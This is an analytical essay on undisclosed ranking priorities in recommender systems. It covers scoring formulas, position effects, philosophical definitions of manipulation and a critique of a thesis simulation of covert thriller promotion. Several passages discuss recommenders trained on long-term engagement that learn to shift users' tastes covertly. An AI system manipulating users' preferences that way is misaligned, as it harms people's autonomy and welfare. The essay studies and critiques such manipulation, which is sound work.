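# Undisclosed prioritisation in recommender systems and its effect on user preferences

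## How recommender systems rank, and where a hidden priority enters

A recommender system is software that selects items for a user and puts them in order. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services use them to suggest songs and films, and social networks use them to fill feeds. The system usually ranks items by predicting which ones fit the user best, or which ones the user is most likely to click, watch or buy. But the company that runs it can also move some items up without telling anyone, perhaps because it owns them or because a supplier pays. An undisclosed ranking rule of this kind is a hidden priority. It can change what people see, but it is harder to tell whether it can change what they like, which depends in large part on how the ranking works.

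### From prediction to list

Platforms use recommender systems because their catalogues are too long for people to read through. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, point out that people faced with a very large choice fall back on shortcuts, such as taking whatever ranks highest. The system starts without full information about anyone's preferences and has to estimate them, mostly from records of what people did earlier on the platform.

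Content-based filtering predicts a user's interest in an item by comparing its properties, such as a book's genre, with those of items the user picked before. Collaborative filtering relies on the behaviour of other users with similar histories. For example, if two users of the short-video platform TikTok have engaged with the same two videos, and one has also engaged with a third, the system may predict that the other will too.

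Either way the result is a number for each item. TikTok's system retrieves a large pool of videos, estimates how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or skip each one, merges those estimates into a single score and sorts from high to low. X (2026), the social network that used to be Twitter, has published the formula for its main feed:

Final score = Σ (weight × P(action))

Here P(action) is the predicted probability that the user will take a given action on a post. Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. The system then keeps the highest-scoring posts. So on a large platform, "fit" tends to mean a weighted sum of the user's predicted actions, with weights the company chose.

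In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) define a recommender system's feedback loop as a cycle in which people's choices supply the data that train the recommender, and its recommendations influence their next choices. In their simulation, the system scores the items and shows each user a short list of the highest-scoring ones. The user picks from the list with some fixed probability and otherwise chooses independently. After several steps, the system retrains on the accumulated picks, and the lists change.

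### The added term

A hidden priority is easiest to write as one more term in the score:

score = fit + weight × priority

Priority can be 1 for the favoured items and 0 for the rest, and the weight sets how strongly priority affects the ranking. With the weight at zero, the formula gives the benchmark ranking, the order users would have seen without the operator's intervention. A very large positive weight guarantees that the favoured items appear at the top of the list, and a large negative weight moves them towards the bottom.

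Real systems have several places where such a term could go. TikTok applies extra "recommendation rules" at different points in the process, one of which ensures that feeds include creators from the user's region. In *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in July 2026 that X had started to favour posts from people who follow each other. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code, the predicted probability of a reply normally has a weight of 5, and an original post from a mutual follower can add a bonus of 15 to that weight. Because the bonus is multiplied by the predicted probability of a reply, a mutual follower's post that the user is unlikely to answer gains very little from it. X wrote this priority into its public code, but it would be hidden if the code were closed and X had not announced the change.

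### What a higher place is worth

Moving an item up matters mainly because people often don't read the whole list and judge every entry on its merits. The position effect is the tendency to choose items near the top because of their position.

In *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand*, Carare (2012) used daily data on the top 100 apps in Apple's App Store to estimate that consumers would pay about $4.50 more for a top-ranked app than for the same app unranked. The effect fell steeply over the first few ranks but was still economically significant halfway down the list. Consumers can also infer from a bestseller rank what other people bought, so some of that $4.50 may reflect trust in other buyers' choices rather than the app's position on the screen.

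Simulations need something more exact, a choice rule that fixes how a simulated user picks from a list. A common one makes the chance of picking an item fall by a constant factor with each place:

P(i) = (α − 1)α^(−i)

Here i is the position in the list and α is a number greater than 1. Each position's chance is 1/α times that of the position above it, and the factor (α − 1) makes the chances add up to 1 over an infinite list. With α = 2, the first item gets 50%, the second 25%, and the third 12.5%.

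Suppose a recommender gives five books fit scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If the operator secretly adds 0.5 to the last book's score, that score becomes 1.0 and the book ranks first.

| Fit of the book | Benchmark ranking | With the hidden bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1st, 50% | 2nd, 25% |
| 0.8 | 2nd, 25% | 3rd, 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 3rd, 12.5% | 4th, 6.3% |
| 0.6 | 4th, 6.3% | 5th, 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 5th, 3.1% | 1st, 50% |

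The worst-fitting book's chance of being the reader's pick rises from about 3% to 50%, and the average fit of a picked book drops from about 0.82 to 0.66. (Each column adds up to 97% because the other 3% belongs to places below the fifth.)

The bonus matters only if it changes the order of the books. A bonus of 0.05 would have no effect, because a score of 0.55 still comes last. Any bonus above 0.4 puts the book first, and a larger one adds nothing. The choice rule does not include fit, so a simulated reader who follows it takes the top book half the time, however poorly the book fits.

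The steepness of the rule is also an assumption, and results can depend heavily on it. With α = 2, first place is worth 16 times as much as fifth. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) instead weights the nth place by n^(−0.8), which approximates the observed effect of rank on click-through rates and makes first place worth only about 3.6 times as much as fifth. The same hidden bonus would appear to have a much larger effect under the first rule than under the second. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) uses an exponential decline, which is the α rule in different notation.

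It isn't clear which curve is right, or whether any single one is. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested 14 variants of choice rule against the film-rating histories of 2,461 users. The steepest exponential rule, equivalent to α of about 4, came closest on average to the mix of genres that people went on to watch, but with one standard recommendation algorithm it was the best match for only 25.8% of users. When Ungruh and colleagues measured overlap in films rather than genres, a rule with a slower, logarithmic decline did best for three of the five algorithms.

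### Exposure, choice, profile, preference

Suppose the reader in the example has nine crime novels on record and the promoted book is a romance. The bonus puts the romance at the top of the list, which changes the reader's exposure (what the system shows, and where). The reader chooses the romance, and the system adds it to the user profile, its record of the reader's tastes. The profile is now one-tenth romance, so a content-based recommender will score the next romance a little higher. If the operator then dropped the bonus, the reader would still see more romance than before.

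All of this can happen without the reader liking romance any more than before, and the reader may even have found the book dull. Preference, meaning what a person would like or choose under fair conditions, is separate from the other three and can stay the same while they change.

Ranking can change what users choose without changing what they prefer. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) includes the extreme case of simulated users who have no preferences. Some always accept the top item, some pick at random, and some favour higher-ranked items. Putting a different item at the top completely changes what the first group chooses.

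The literature does not always distinguish these terms. Ungruh and colleagues use a measure called "preference alignment", which compares the average genre mix of the items in two profiles. This is a sensible way to test a simulation, but it measures a record of consumption. Barlacchi and colleagues separate the system's estimate of relevance from a score for the user's "intrinsic preference", a distinction many simulations need. However, their formula for the second score combines the item's popularity with the user's past activity and some random noise, and the simulation recalculates it as it runs, so a change in that score would be weak evidence about anyone's taste.

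Asking people directly is better, but a predicted rating shown on the screen can pull a user's own rating towards it, as *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (Adomavicius, Leitner and colleagues, 2021) describes. A reader who gives the romance four stars next to a displayed prediction of four and a half may be partly repeating the prediction. In simulations, such skewed ratings fed into later predictions and made the data steadily noisier.

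Changes in exposure, choices and preferences each need separate evidence. Server logs can establish that exposure changed. To show that the bonus altered choices, a study has to compare picks under the promoted ranking with picks under the benchmark. To show a preference shift, a change in preference between two points in time, a study needs a test that the bonus cannot affect, such as offering the same reader crime and romance in random order some weeks later.

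### Where the priority comes from

The bonus in the book example is a priority that an operator writes in. Fletcher and colleagues mention some commercial motives for doing this. A platform may own one of the competing suppliers, or some content may cost it less or earn it more. In a case like this, anyone with access to the code can get the benchmark just by setting the weight to zero and running the ranking again.

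A system can also learn a priority that nobody wrote. Fletcher and colleagues describe recommenders that aim only at relevance but still favour items that are already popular, a bias that the feedback loop can then amplify. Other systems use reinforcement learning, training by trial and error to maximise a reward summed over time. If steering users towards certain items raises later reward, training can favour that steering even if no engineer intended it. A researcher cannot remove a learned priority by setting a weight to zero, because it is part of the system's estimate of how well an item fits the user. The researcher needs another comparison, such as a system trained towards a different goal. A system can also combine learned and hand-written priorities. X described its May 2026 release as free of hand-engineered features, but by July the system had the hand-written bonus for mutual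 followers.

Outsiders can also create a priority by using bots or fake reviews to make an item look more popular than it is. This deception targets the operator as well as its users, and the remedies are different. The subject here is priorities that operators write in or that their systems learn.

### Why so much of the evidence is simulated

The direct way to study a hidden priority would be to switch it on for half of a platform's users and follow both halves for a year or two. Outside researchers can seldom run such an experiment. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles and noted that large technology companies own most of the data and are reluctant to share them. Platforms routinely run controlled tests, but outsiders have little access to the results. Adomavicius and colleagues add that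 long field experiments can be prohibitively expensive and that laboratory studies with users tend to last only one short session.

Many researchers therefore use agent-based models, computer simulations in which many simulated individuals follow set rules and the researcher observes the overall result. The version that Adomavicius and colleagues outline begins with a population of users, a catalogue, some ratings and a first list of recommendations for each user. In every round, some users consume a recommended item according to a choice rule, form an opinion of it and perhaps rate it. The recommender then updates its data and prepares new lists, and the program records how good the predictions were. Zhang (2020), in *Consumption and Performance*, used a framework of this type to examine a wide range of conditions over time, which is typically not feasible on a live system. The main finding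 was that users' reliance on recommendations tends to make a recommender less useful in the long run.

Simulation is useful for studying hidden priorities because a researcher can run the same population twice, once with the bonus's weight at zero and once at 0.5, and attribute the difference to the bonus. The researcher can also inspect preferences directly, since each simulated user's taste is stored as a set of numbers.

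Simulated users' tastes change only if the programmer wrote a rule that changes them. Pappalardo and colleagues give a general warning that simulations depend on heavy assumptions and have limited power to reveal unexpected outcomes, and this applies especially to preferences. If simulated tastes are fixed, the model can show changes in exposure, choice and profile, but never a preference shift. If a rule moves a user's taste towards whatever the user last consumed, some shift is close to guaranteed once the bonus changes what users consume. Such a model can usefully estimate how large the shift would be, and under which conditions, if people really do change as the rule assumes.

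## When hidden steering counts as manipulation

Even if a study showed that a hidden bonus for romance novels made readers like romance more, that would not settle whether the shop had manipulated them. A friend who lends someone a good romance can have the same effect, and few people would call that manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the two cases, and their definitions require different evidence.

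### Hidden influence and careless influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the definition closest to the idea of a hidden priority. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Online manipulation is manipulation using information technology. *Hidden Intentions Behind Recommender Systems* (Mondragón Briseño, 2024) builds a simulated book recommender around this definition.

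Covertness is meant to separate manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which people usually notice when they are subjected to them. Persuasion gives people reasons to consider, and coercion narrows their options until only one is rational. Deception counts as a special case of manipulation because planting a false belief is one way to influence someone covertly.

Susser and colleagues discuss a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level and the rest above or below, an arrangement very close to a ranked list. They call this plausibly manipulative because it works outside the diner's awareness and relies on a bias, but say a large enough benefit might justify it.

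A hidden bonus in a ranking less obviously exploits a weakness. Taking the top book is a sensible shortcut as long as the ranking reflects how well the books suit the reader. The bonus makes this shortcut unreliable without the reader knowing, so the reader's usually helpful habit starts to benefit the supplier instead. That seems close enough to what the definition requires.

Susser and colleagues also summarise older accounts of manipulation, following the philosopher Robert Noggle. Some philosophers define it as influence that bypasses rational deliberation, with subliminal messages as the classic example. Others define it as trickery, in which the manipulator leads someone along by tempting them or stoking their jealousy, as Iago does in *Othello*. Still others define it as pressure that falls short of coercion. A hidden bonus could be trickery if it leads readers to believe that the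 top book suits them best. It could bypass deliberation if they take the top book without wondering why it is there. But it puts no real pressure on them, because they can pick the second book without penalty.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the idea that manipulation has to be hidden. Guilt trips are a common example in this debate, since people can see what is happening and still give in. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are covert attempts that failed. Once people know that someone is trying to influence them, they can weigh that fact like any other. This reply seems weaker for rankings than for guilt trips, because a reader may know that the top place is for sale and still choose the item there out of habit.

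According to Klenk, manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants a certain effect and is indifferent to whether the method reveals any reasons to the target. *Rethinking Manipulation*, a later post by Klenk, replaces the term "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. The post gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. This isn't quite deception, because they need not want anyone to believe something false, but they choose what to share with little regard for giving anyone reasons.

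On this account, the test for a hidden priority is why the operator put the book at the top, rather than what the reader knew. If the operator put it there because a supplier paid, and would have done so whether or not the book suited the reader, the influence is careless. The drawback is that many shop windows and advertising jingles would probably count as manipulation too.

### Four axes and three cases

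*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes instead of settling on one definition. It focuses mainly on systems that manipulate people without the designers intending it.

- Incentive: a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. One way to check is to draw a diagram of causes and look for a path that runs from the system's actions, through the user's tastes, to the reward.
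- Intent: a system has intent if it makes sense to describe it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness. The point is to separate a systematic pattern from an accident.
- Covertness: this is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: on the definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it.

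Carroll and colleagues find problems with using incentives, intent, harm and covertness to define manipulation. An incentive isn't sufficient, because a system with too little data or training may never act on it. It isn't necessary either, since an untrained system could in principle behave manipulatively by chance. There is no agreed way to measure intent, and judgements of harm depend on values. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is likely to be a prerequisite. But people may not know the ranking rule, how the system was trained, or that a system is operating at all, and it isn't clear which kind of ignorance matters.

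The first case is a paid placement without a label. A publisher pays an online bookshop to put a romance at the top of the list, and readers assume that the order reflects their tastes. The bookshop raises the book's ranking with a bonus, written by hand as one line of code. The incentive (the fee) and the intent (to sell more copies) therefore belong to the bookshop and not to the software. The placement is manipulation on both the covert-influence account and Klenk's.

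However, the company intends to change what people buy. The publisher profits from the sale whether or not the reader ends up liking romance. So evidence that a placement was covert and effective does not by itself show that it manipulated anyone's preferences.

Now suppose the shop adds the word "sponsored". If readers notice and understand the label, the influence is no longer covert. But Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are targets of manipulation doesn't neutralise it unless they also understand who is behind it, what the strategy is and why. They are especially critical of native advertising, which imitates the non-commercial content around it. Most readers may learn nothing from a faint label on such an advertisement.

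Even a clear label may not stop a paid placement from being manipulative on Klenk's account. Readers learn one relevant fact from the label, but the book is still at the top because someone paid. The placement could also count as manipulative on an account based on bypassing deliberation, if people keep picking the top item without thinking.

Carroll and colleagues argue instead that people who know about an influence are persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. This is slightly odd, because a reader who dislikes the sponsored book can scroll past it. The shop therefore hasn't coerced anyone under the definition of coercion that Carroll and colleagues cite, which requires there to be only one acceptable option.

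The hardest case is a feed that a company trains to maximise watch time. Suppose people who develop a taste for true crime watch more videos, and the trained system comes to recommend more true crime to people who are close to developing that taste. No one at the company chose this effect or knows about it.

If a recommender's reward covers months of watching, it has an incentive to change users' tastes, because its recommendations can affect those tastes and the tastes affect its later reward. A system that maximises only the next click has no such incentive within a single round of training, although Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning for profit might have a similar effect.

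Susser and colleagues require intention, so on a strict reading the feed doesn't manipulate anyone. Counting the company's decision to train for watch time as intention stretches the word, because the company never aimed at anyone's taste for true crime. Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* fits the case more easily because it focuses on non-accidental influence, which is wider than intended influence. The feed selects videos for watch time, regardless of whether they give the viewer a reason for anything.

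Experiments can help establish whether the influence is accidental. Several formal definitions of intent depend on what a system "expects" to happen, which is hard to find out when its model of the world is only implicit. Carroll and colleagues point to a more practical test, based on whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In a simulation, a researcher could make users' tastes more or less responsive to recommendations, retrain the system under each setting, and compare what it recommends. If the true-crime pattern disappears when tastes are fixed, the system was probably exploiting changes in taste.

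Any of the three cases could leave people worse off, or better off if the promoted item is good. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people even when the outcome is good, because it interferes with their capacity to decide for reasons they recognise as their own. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy has to be shown empirically rather than inferred from the definition of manipulation. If they are right, evidence of manipulation is not enough to establish harm.

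### Steered away from what?

A ranking steers people only relative to some other ranking, and no ranking is neutral. Even alphabetical order favours some authors. Franck and Peitz (2026) argue in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* that an unfiltered list is generally not a useful benchmark for a platform, because selecting and ordering are part of the service.

Their alternative appears in a companion paper, Franck and Peitz's *Recommendation Power* (2026), which classifies the objectives that can guide a platform's recommendations. It contrasts an "independent-advice benchmark" with fifteen other objectives that may lead recommendations to depart from it, such as sponsorship and sales of the platform's own goods. The benchmark is roughly what a user would hear from an adviser with no stake in the outcome.

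But independent advisers could still disagree about what to recommend. Franck and Peitz illustrate the choices with a simple scoring rule:

score = v − αp

Here v is the offer's estimated value to the user, p is its price, and α is the weight given to the price. With α = 0 the system ranks by value alone, and with α = 1 it ranks by what the user gains after paying. Suppose one book is worth £12 to a reader and costs £9, and another is worth £10 and costs £5. The first book ranks higher when α = 0, by 12 to 10, the second ranks higher when α = 1, by 5 to 3, and they tie when α = 0.5.

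The order of a list doesn't reveal the motive behind it. An observer who took α = 1 as the benchmark might accuse a shop that used α = 0 of pushing expensive books, and the shop could answer that it was recommending the books people would enjoy most. But the same ranking can come from caring about sellers. If every offer costs the same to supply, giving weight λ to the buyer's gain and 1 − λ to the seller's is equivalent to setting α = 2 − 1/λ, so equal weights give α = 0.

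Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, compare preferences instead of rankings. Their paper is about how to align AI systems with human preferences that change as people use the systems. They propose a limit on how far a system may move someone's preferences away from where a baseline policy would have left them:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

In this formula, θ_t stands for the person's preferences at time t, π is the system's policy (its rule for choosing what to do), and π₀ is the baseline policy. E is an average over the possible outcomes under each policy, and d measures distance. A policy is acceptable only if Δ stays below a ceiling at every moment and the sum of Δ over the whole period stays within a budget.

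Suppose a reader's taste for romance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while the bonus is on. With the benchmark ranking, it would have risen to 0.13, so the bonus caused only 0.07 of the 0.10 rise. A study that only compared the reader's taste before and after would overstate the bonus's effect by more than 40%.

The formula can also miss an effect because it compares averages. In a group where the bonus attracts half of the readers to romance and puts the other half off by the same amount, Δ is zero. Δ also measures influence rather than manipulation, because it doesn't account for disclosure and is the same for a labelled and an unlabelled placement that move tastes equally far.

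Kanwal and Tran say that the choice of baseline depends on the context. Sometimes it might be minimal intervention, while for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when people's current course includes something like addiction. Carroll and colleagues have similar doubts about "natural shifts", the changes people would undergo without a recommender. "Without a recommender" could mean random recommendations, newest first, a competitor's system or no platform at all. Natural shifts might also make people more polarised, in which case staying close to them would not be a sign of health.

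A study of a hand-written priority needs only a baseline policy for estimating what people's preferences would have been, and the benchmark ranking will serve as that baseline. The ranking doesn't have to be neutral, and it isn't, since the underlying system may already favour whatever keeps people clicking. Independent advice, a standard for what the list should have been, becomes relevant when someone claims that the bonus made the recommendations worse. For a learned priority, it could also suggest what goal to give a comparison system.

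Both benchmarks are harder to apply over time. Franck and Peitz distinguish comparisons that hold the market fixed from comparisons that let businesses respond to a different ranking rule. The two can give different estimates of the effect on welfare, even with opposite signs. If romances get the top places for long enough, publishers may commission more of them, and the changed catalogue may then influence readers' tastes along with the ranking, which a short experiment would miss.

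### Preferences that change innocently

People's preferences change all the time without anyone manipulating them. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that they vary with age, hunger, scarcity and the wording of a question. After choosing between two options, people also often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

This is a plausible way for a hidden priority to really change preferences. A reader who is undecided between crime and romance takes the romance that a shop promotes, and becomes fonder of romance from having chosen it. The same psychological process would follow a friend's suggestion, so if the shop did something wrong, the wrong must lie in how it brought about the choice.

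People's preferences can change without manipulation, and many changes do them good, as when a news recommender keeps someone informed. Carroll and colleagues therefore criticise earlier work by Zhu and colleagues for equating manipulation with any significant change in preference. Other researchers have proposed a more cautious rule that treats all intentional influence as manipulative, even when it does no harm. That rule would include a system that orders maths exercises, even though the system is useful only because it changes what students believe, and students can ask for that change.

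One way to separate welcome from unwelcome changes is to ask people about their meta-preferences, meaning how they want their own habits and tastes to develop. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and take the answers into account. A platform could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of a change. Kanwal and Tran build this second idea into a constraint called reflective endorsement, which uses the person's preferences at the end to evaluate the whole course of events.

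Later approval is a weak test on its own. A reader who has come to love romance will probably be glad of it, however the change came about, so very effective manipulation could easily pass the test. Asking beforehand avoids this problem, but someone who has never read a romance may not know enough about the genre to say whether they want to love it. Carroll and colleagues add that philosophers dispute whether the judgements of someone's earlier and later selves can be compared. They also point out that platforms have a conflict of interest with some of their users' wishes, and that a few of those wishes may be wrong to respect.

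A better test might be to tell people about the bonus first and then ask whether they endorse the change. Susser and colleagues describe autonomy partly as being able to endorse one's reasons on reflection, and people can hardly reflect on a reason hidden from them. Even this test is imperfect, because learning that a shop steered them could put people off a book they had enjoyed.

### What a study would have to show

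These arguments lead to seven conditions. A study that meets the first four has good evidence that a hidden priority caused a preference shift. The fifth and sixth concern whether the shift was manipulation, and the seventh applies only if the study also claims harm.

1. The study specifies the benchmark ranking and the priority, including which items the system favoured and how strongly.
2. Comparable users receive the two rankings over the same period, so that innocent changes affect both groups. With real people, this calls for random assignment.
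3. The study measures preferences, and not just choices or profiles, before and after, in the same way for both groups, with a test that the priority cannot affect. The final test comes late enough to rule out a passing mood.
4. If the users are simulated, evidence from real people supports the rule that changes their tastes.
5. Users don't know about the priority and couldn't easily find out. Ideally a third group gets the same favoured items with a clear explanation. If their preferences shift just as much, concealment was not what produced the shift. Klenk's account doesn't require this condition, because it allows manipulation to be open.
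6. There is evidence of why the system favours those items. For a hand-written priority, this means the operator's purpose. For a learned one, it means a test of whether the system would recommend something else if users' tastes could not move.
7. A claim of harm rests on a standard other than the shift itself, such as what users said beforehand that they wanted, or what they think of the change once they know about the priority.

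## An agent-based model of a book recommender with a hidden priority

The most direct test of whether a hidden priority can change preferences is a simulation that Mondragón Briseño built for a master's thesis at TU Delft. Klenk supervised the thesis, although it defines manipulation as covert influence, a definition Klenk rejects. Mondragón Briseño graduated in September 2024 and does not seem to have published a journal or conference version.

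In the simulation, secretly putting thrillers at the top of the list shifted readers' tastes by an average of 9.79% over 500 days, compared with 2.58% without the hidden priority. But the thesis's code and results suggest that much of this difference follows from how the model defines taste and how extreme the priority is, so the result is weak evidence about real readers.

### Readers, books and conditions

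The data come from Goodreads, a website where people record, rate and review books. The full dataset has 876,145 users and about 229 million interactions between users and books. Adding a book to a list counts as an interaction, so a user's record may include books they never read.

Mondragón Briseño drew a sample of 150 users, whose records contain 5,196 interactions with 3,387 different books. The sample is small partly because the author's computer couldn't handle a much larger one. It has three groups of 50 readers, who differ in how often they ask for a recommendation and read a book:

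| Group | Books per year | Chance of reading on a given day | Expected books in 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0–5 | 0.69% | 3.5 |
| Selective | 6–20 | 3.47% | 17 |
| Avid | 21–50 | 9.72% | 49 |

Groups of equal size are easier to compare, but they don't match the general population. The thesis cites a survey in which the median American adult read four books a year, so an average over these 150 readers gives avid readers too much weight.

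Each reader has a taste vector, a list of 16 numbers that count how many books on the reader's record belong to each genre. Each book also has a list of 16 numbers, which are votes by Goodreads users on its genre. The simulation has four conditions:

- No priority: the system ranks books by how well their genres match the reader's record. This is the benchmark ranking.
- Covert: the system puts thrillers first, and no reader knows.
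- Half informed: the system puts thrillers first, but half of the readers know about it.
- Half informed, with social influence: each reader also follows the five readers with the most similar tastes, and the books those five have read go to the top of the list.

Mondragón Briseño ran each condition 20 times with the same 150 readers. Repeating the runs averages out chance variation in which books the readers pick, but not in which readers were sampled.

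### One day in the simulation

Take a selective reader in the covert condition. On each simulated day, the program goes through these steps:

1. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.0347, the reader does nothing that day, which is what happens on about 28 days out of 29.
2. Otherwise, the program scores every book by comparing its genre votes with the reader's genre counts. Thrillers get a score of 1.0, the highest possible, whatever the reader's tastes are.
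3. The program sorts the books by score, keeps the top 50 and gives each one a chance of being picked under the position rule with α = 2.
4. It removes any books that are already on the reader's record and picks one of the others at random, using those chances as weights.
5. It adds 1 to the reader's count for every genre in which the chosen book has at least one vote. The next list will use the new counts.
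6. The reader may also leave a rating, which depends on how well the book's genres match the reader's record.

To check that this worked, Mondragón Briseño followed a single reader for 50 days without any priority. The reader finished one fantasy book, on day 34, and the counts for fantasy and fiction each rose by 1.

None of these steps depends on whether the reader enjoyed the book. The program stores the reader's rating with the book, but the recommender ranks by genre and never uses the rating. A reader who hated a thriller would have the same counts as one who loved it, and would get the same recommendations.

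### Measuring the shift

The thesis compares each reader's taste vector at the start and at the end using cosine similarity, which measures how close two lists of numbers are to having the same direction:

S(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A · B is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. ‖A‖, the length of A, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Similarity is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no genre in common. The shift is 1 minus the average similarity, written as a percentage.

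Suppose a reader's record has 8 fiction books and 2 thrillers, and the reader then finishes 4 more thrillers. The vector goes from (8, 2) to (8, 6):

S = (8 × 8 + 2 × 6) / (√68 × √100) = 76 / 82.5 = 0.922

The first reader's shift is therefore 7.8%. A second reader, with 32 fiction books and 8 thrillers on record, reads the same 4 thrillers and shifts by 0.65%. The first reader's measured shift is 12 times as large, even though both readers started with one thriller in every five books.

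This makes some sense for a user profile, since each new book adds more information when the system has little data about someone. It makes much less sense for a preference, because people who have logged ten books on a website may have read hundreds before they joined. There is no obvious reason why four thrillers should change their tastes 12 times as much.

The measure also depends on how the data divide up genres. One example book in the thesis has 14,576 votes for each of mystery, thriller and crime, which suggests that the source data had a single count for all three and that the thesis entered it three times. Reading a thriller therefore adds 1 to at least three of the 16 numbers. In the example above, counting thrillers this way would raise the first reader's shift from 7.8% to 12.5%, even though the reader has read the same books. If the thrillers also counted as fiction, as the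 example book does, the shift would be 4.6%.

Small numbers of votes cause a similar problem. The example book has only 88 votes for romance, but finishing it adds as much to the reader's romance count as to the thriller count. Some of the measured shift therefore occurs in genres that the hidden priority had little to do with.

### Results

| Condition | Average shift | Median similarity | Average similarity as an angle |
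|---|---|---|---|
| No priority | 2.58% | 0.98 | 13.0° |
| Covert | 9.79% | 0.91 | 25.6° |
| Half informed | 4.01% | 0.97 | 16.3° |
| Half informed, with social influence | 3.64% | 0.97 | 15.5° |

The shift isn't a share of anything, although Mondragón Briseño takes the second figure to mean that readers' choices ended up nearly 10% away from their original preferences. In the example with 8 fiction books and 2 thrillers, the measure gave a shift of 7.8%, even though thrillers went from 20% of the record to 43%.

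The size of the difference between conditions also depends on how the shift is measured. Measured as 1 minus the cosine, the covert shift is 3.8 times the benchmark shift, and the thesis offers this increase of 279.5% as a reference point for regulators. Measured as an angle, the covert change is only about twice as large, 25.6° against 13.0°. The ratios differ because 1 minus the cosine grows roughly with the square of a small angle, so doubling the angle nearly quadruples the shift. Neither measure gives the true size of the effect, so some outside standard is needed to judge whether it is large.

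In every condition, the individual readers who shifted most were casual readers. One reader's similarity fell to about 0.5 (an angle of 60°) under the covert priority. Mondragón Briseño attributes this to the cold-start problem, the difficulty of recommending well to users with little history. That difficulty may play a part, but short records would produce the same pattern even without it. If someone has three books on record, the next two can easily turn the vector, and the simulation may end before other books balance them out. Apart from these extremes, the three groups showed fairly similar patterns.

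### Why thrillers

Before the main runs, Mondragón Briseño tested 108 configurations in a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's results depend on its settings. Of the 27 priority settings, 16 promoted a single genre and 11 promoted a random share of the books, from 0% to 100%. Mondragón Briseño combined each setting with all or half of the readers uninformed and with social influence on or off, and simulated each combination for 360 days.

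The analysis uses medians, because a few readers changed a great deal and some didn't change at all. Promoting a single genre tended to have a larger effect than promoting random books, because thrillers, for example, all pull a record in much the same direction. Thriller, romance and paranormal were among the genres with the largest shifts.

The author then chose thrillers for the main experiment, partly because their effect was considerable. Thrillers are also neither very common nor very rare in the data, and they form a clearer category than "fiction". The main runs used a new sample of readers, so the 9.79% can't simply be a fluke carried over from the first sample. But thrillers were among the most responsive of the 16 genres, and a typical genre would probably have given a smaller number.

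### A list of nothing but thrillers

The hidden priority in this model is about as strong as possible. Every thriller gets a score of exactly 1.0, and an ordinary book almost never matches a reader's record that closely. The catalogue of 3,387 books very likely includes more than 50 thrillers, so thrillers should fill all 50 places on the list, leaving an uninformed reader nothing else to choose from.

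Everyone should also get nearly the same list, because the code's sorting function leaves books with the same score in their original order, which doesn't depend on the reader. The results fit this closely. In the covert condition, the three most popular books (numbers 205, 218 and 228 in the dataset) averaged 141, 137 and 130 readers out of 150. A rough calculation from the reading rates gives about 143 readers for a book that is first on everyone's list and 138 for one that is second.

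This is an odd way to model covert influence, because a romance reader who got only thrillers for 500 days would surely notice. A real shop would more likely add one or two promoted books to a list that otherwise suited the reader, and the simulation doesn't cover that case. Even the weakest random priority in the sensitivity analysis promoted a tenth of the catalogue, or about 390 books, enough to fill the list several times over. This may be why Mondragón Briseño found no clear overall pattern when varying the share of promoted books.

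The benchmark isn't very personal either. Without any priority, the most popular book still had about 85 readers out of 150. Most records contain a lot of general fiction, so a book with a typical mix of genres scores well for many people. The 2.58% shift depends partly on this ranking method, so a different benchmark could have given a different figure.

### How much the model assumes

In the simulation, the ranking determines what people read, and what they read determines their taste. Each reader has a single vector that serves as both the user profile and the preference, so the model can't represent someone who reads a promoted thriller but still prefers romance.

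Mondragón Briseño anticipates the charge of circularity and accepts that changing the model's priority will almost certainly change preferences, but argues that the simulation measures the size of the change, which is hard to estimate in advance because of the random choices.

This is not a good answer, because the size doesn't depend on anything uncertain about how people respond to the list. An uninformed reader who sees only thrillers will pick a thriller under any position rule, and the rule affects only which one. Someone with the 150 starting records could get close to the covert result by adding the expected number of thrillers to each record and calculating the similarity. The size therefore depends mainly on how long the starting records are, how much people read and how thrillers are labelled in the data.

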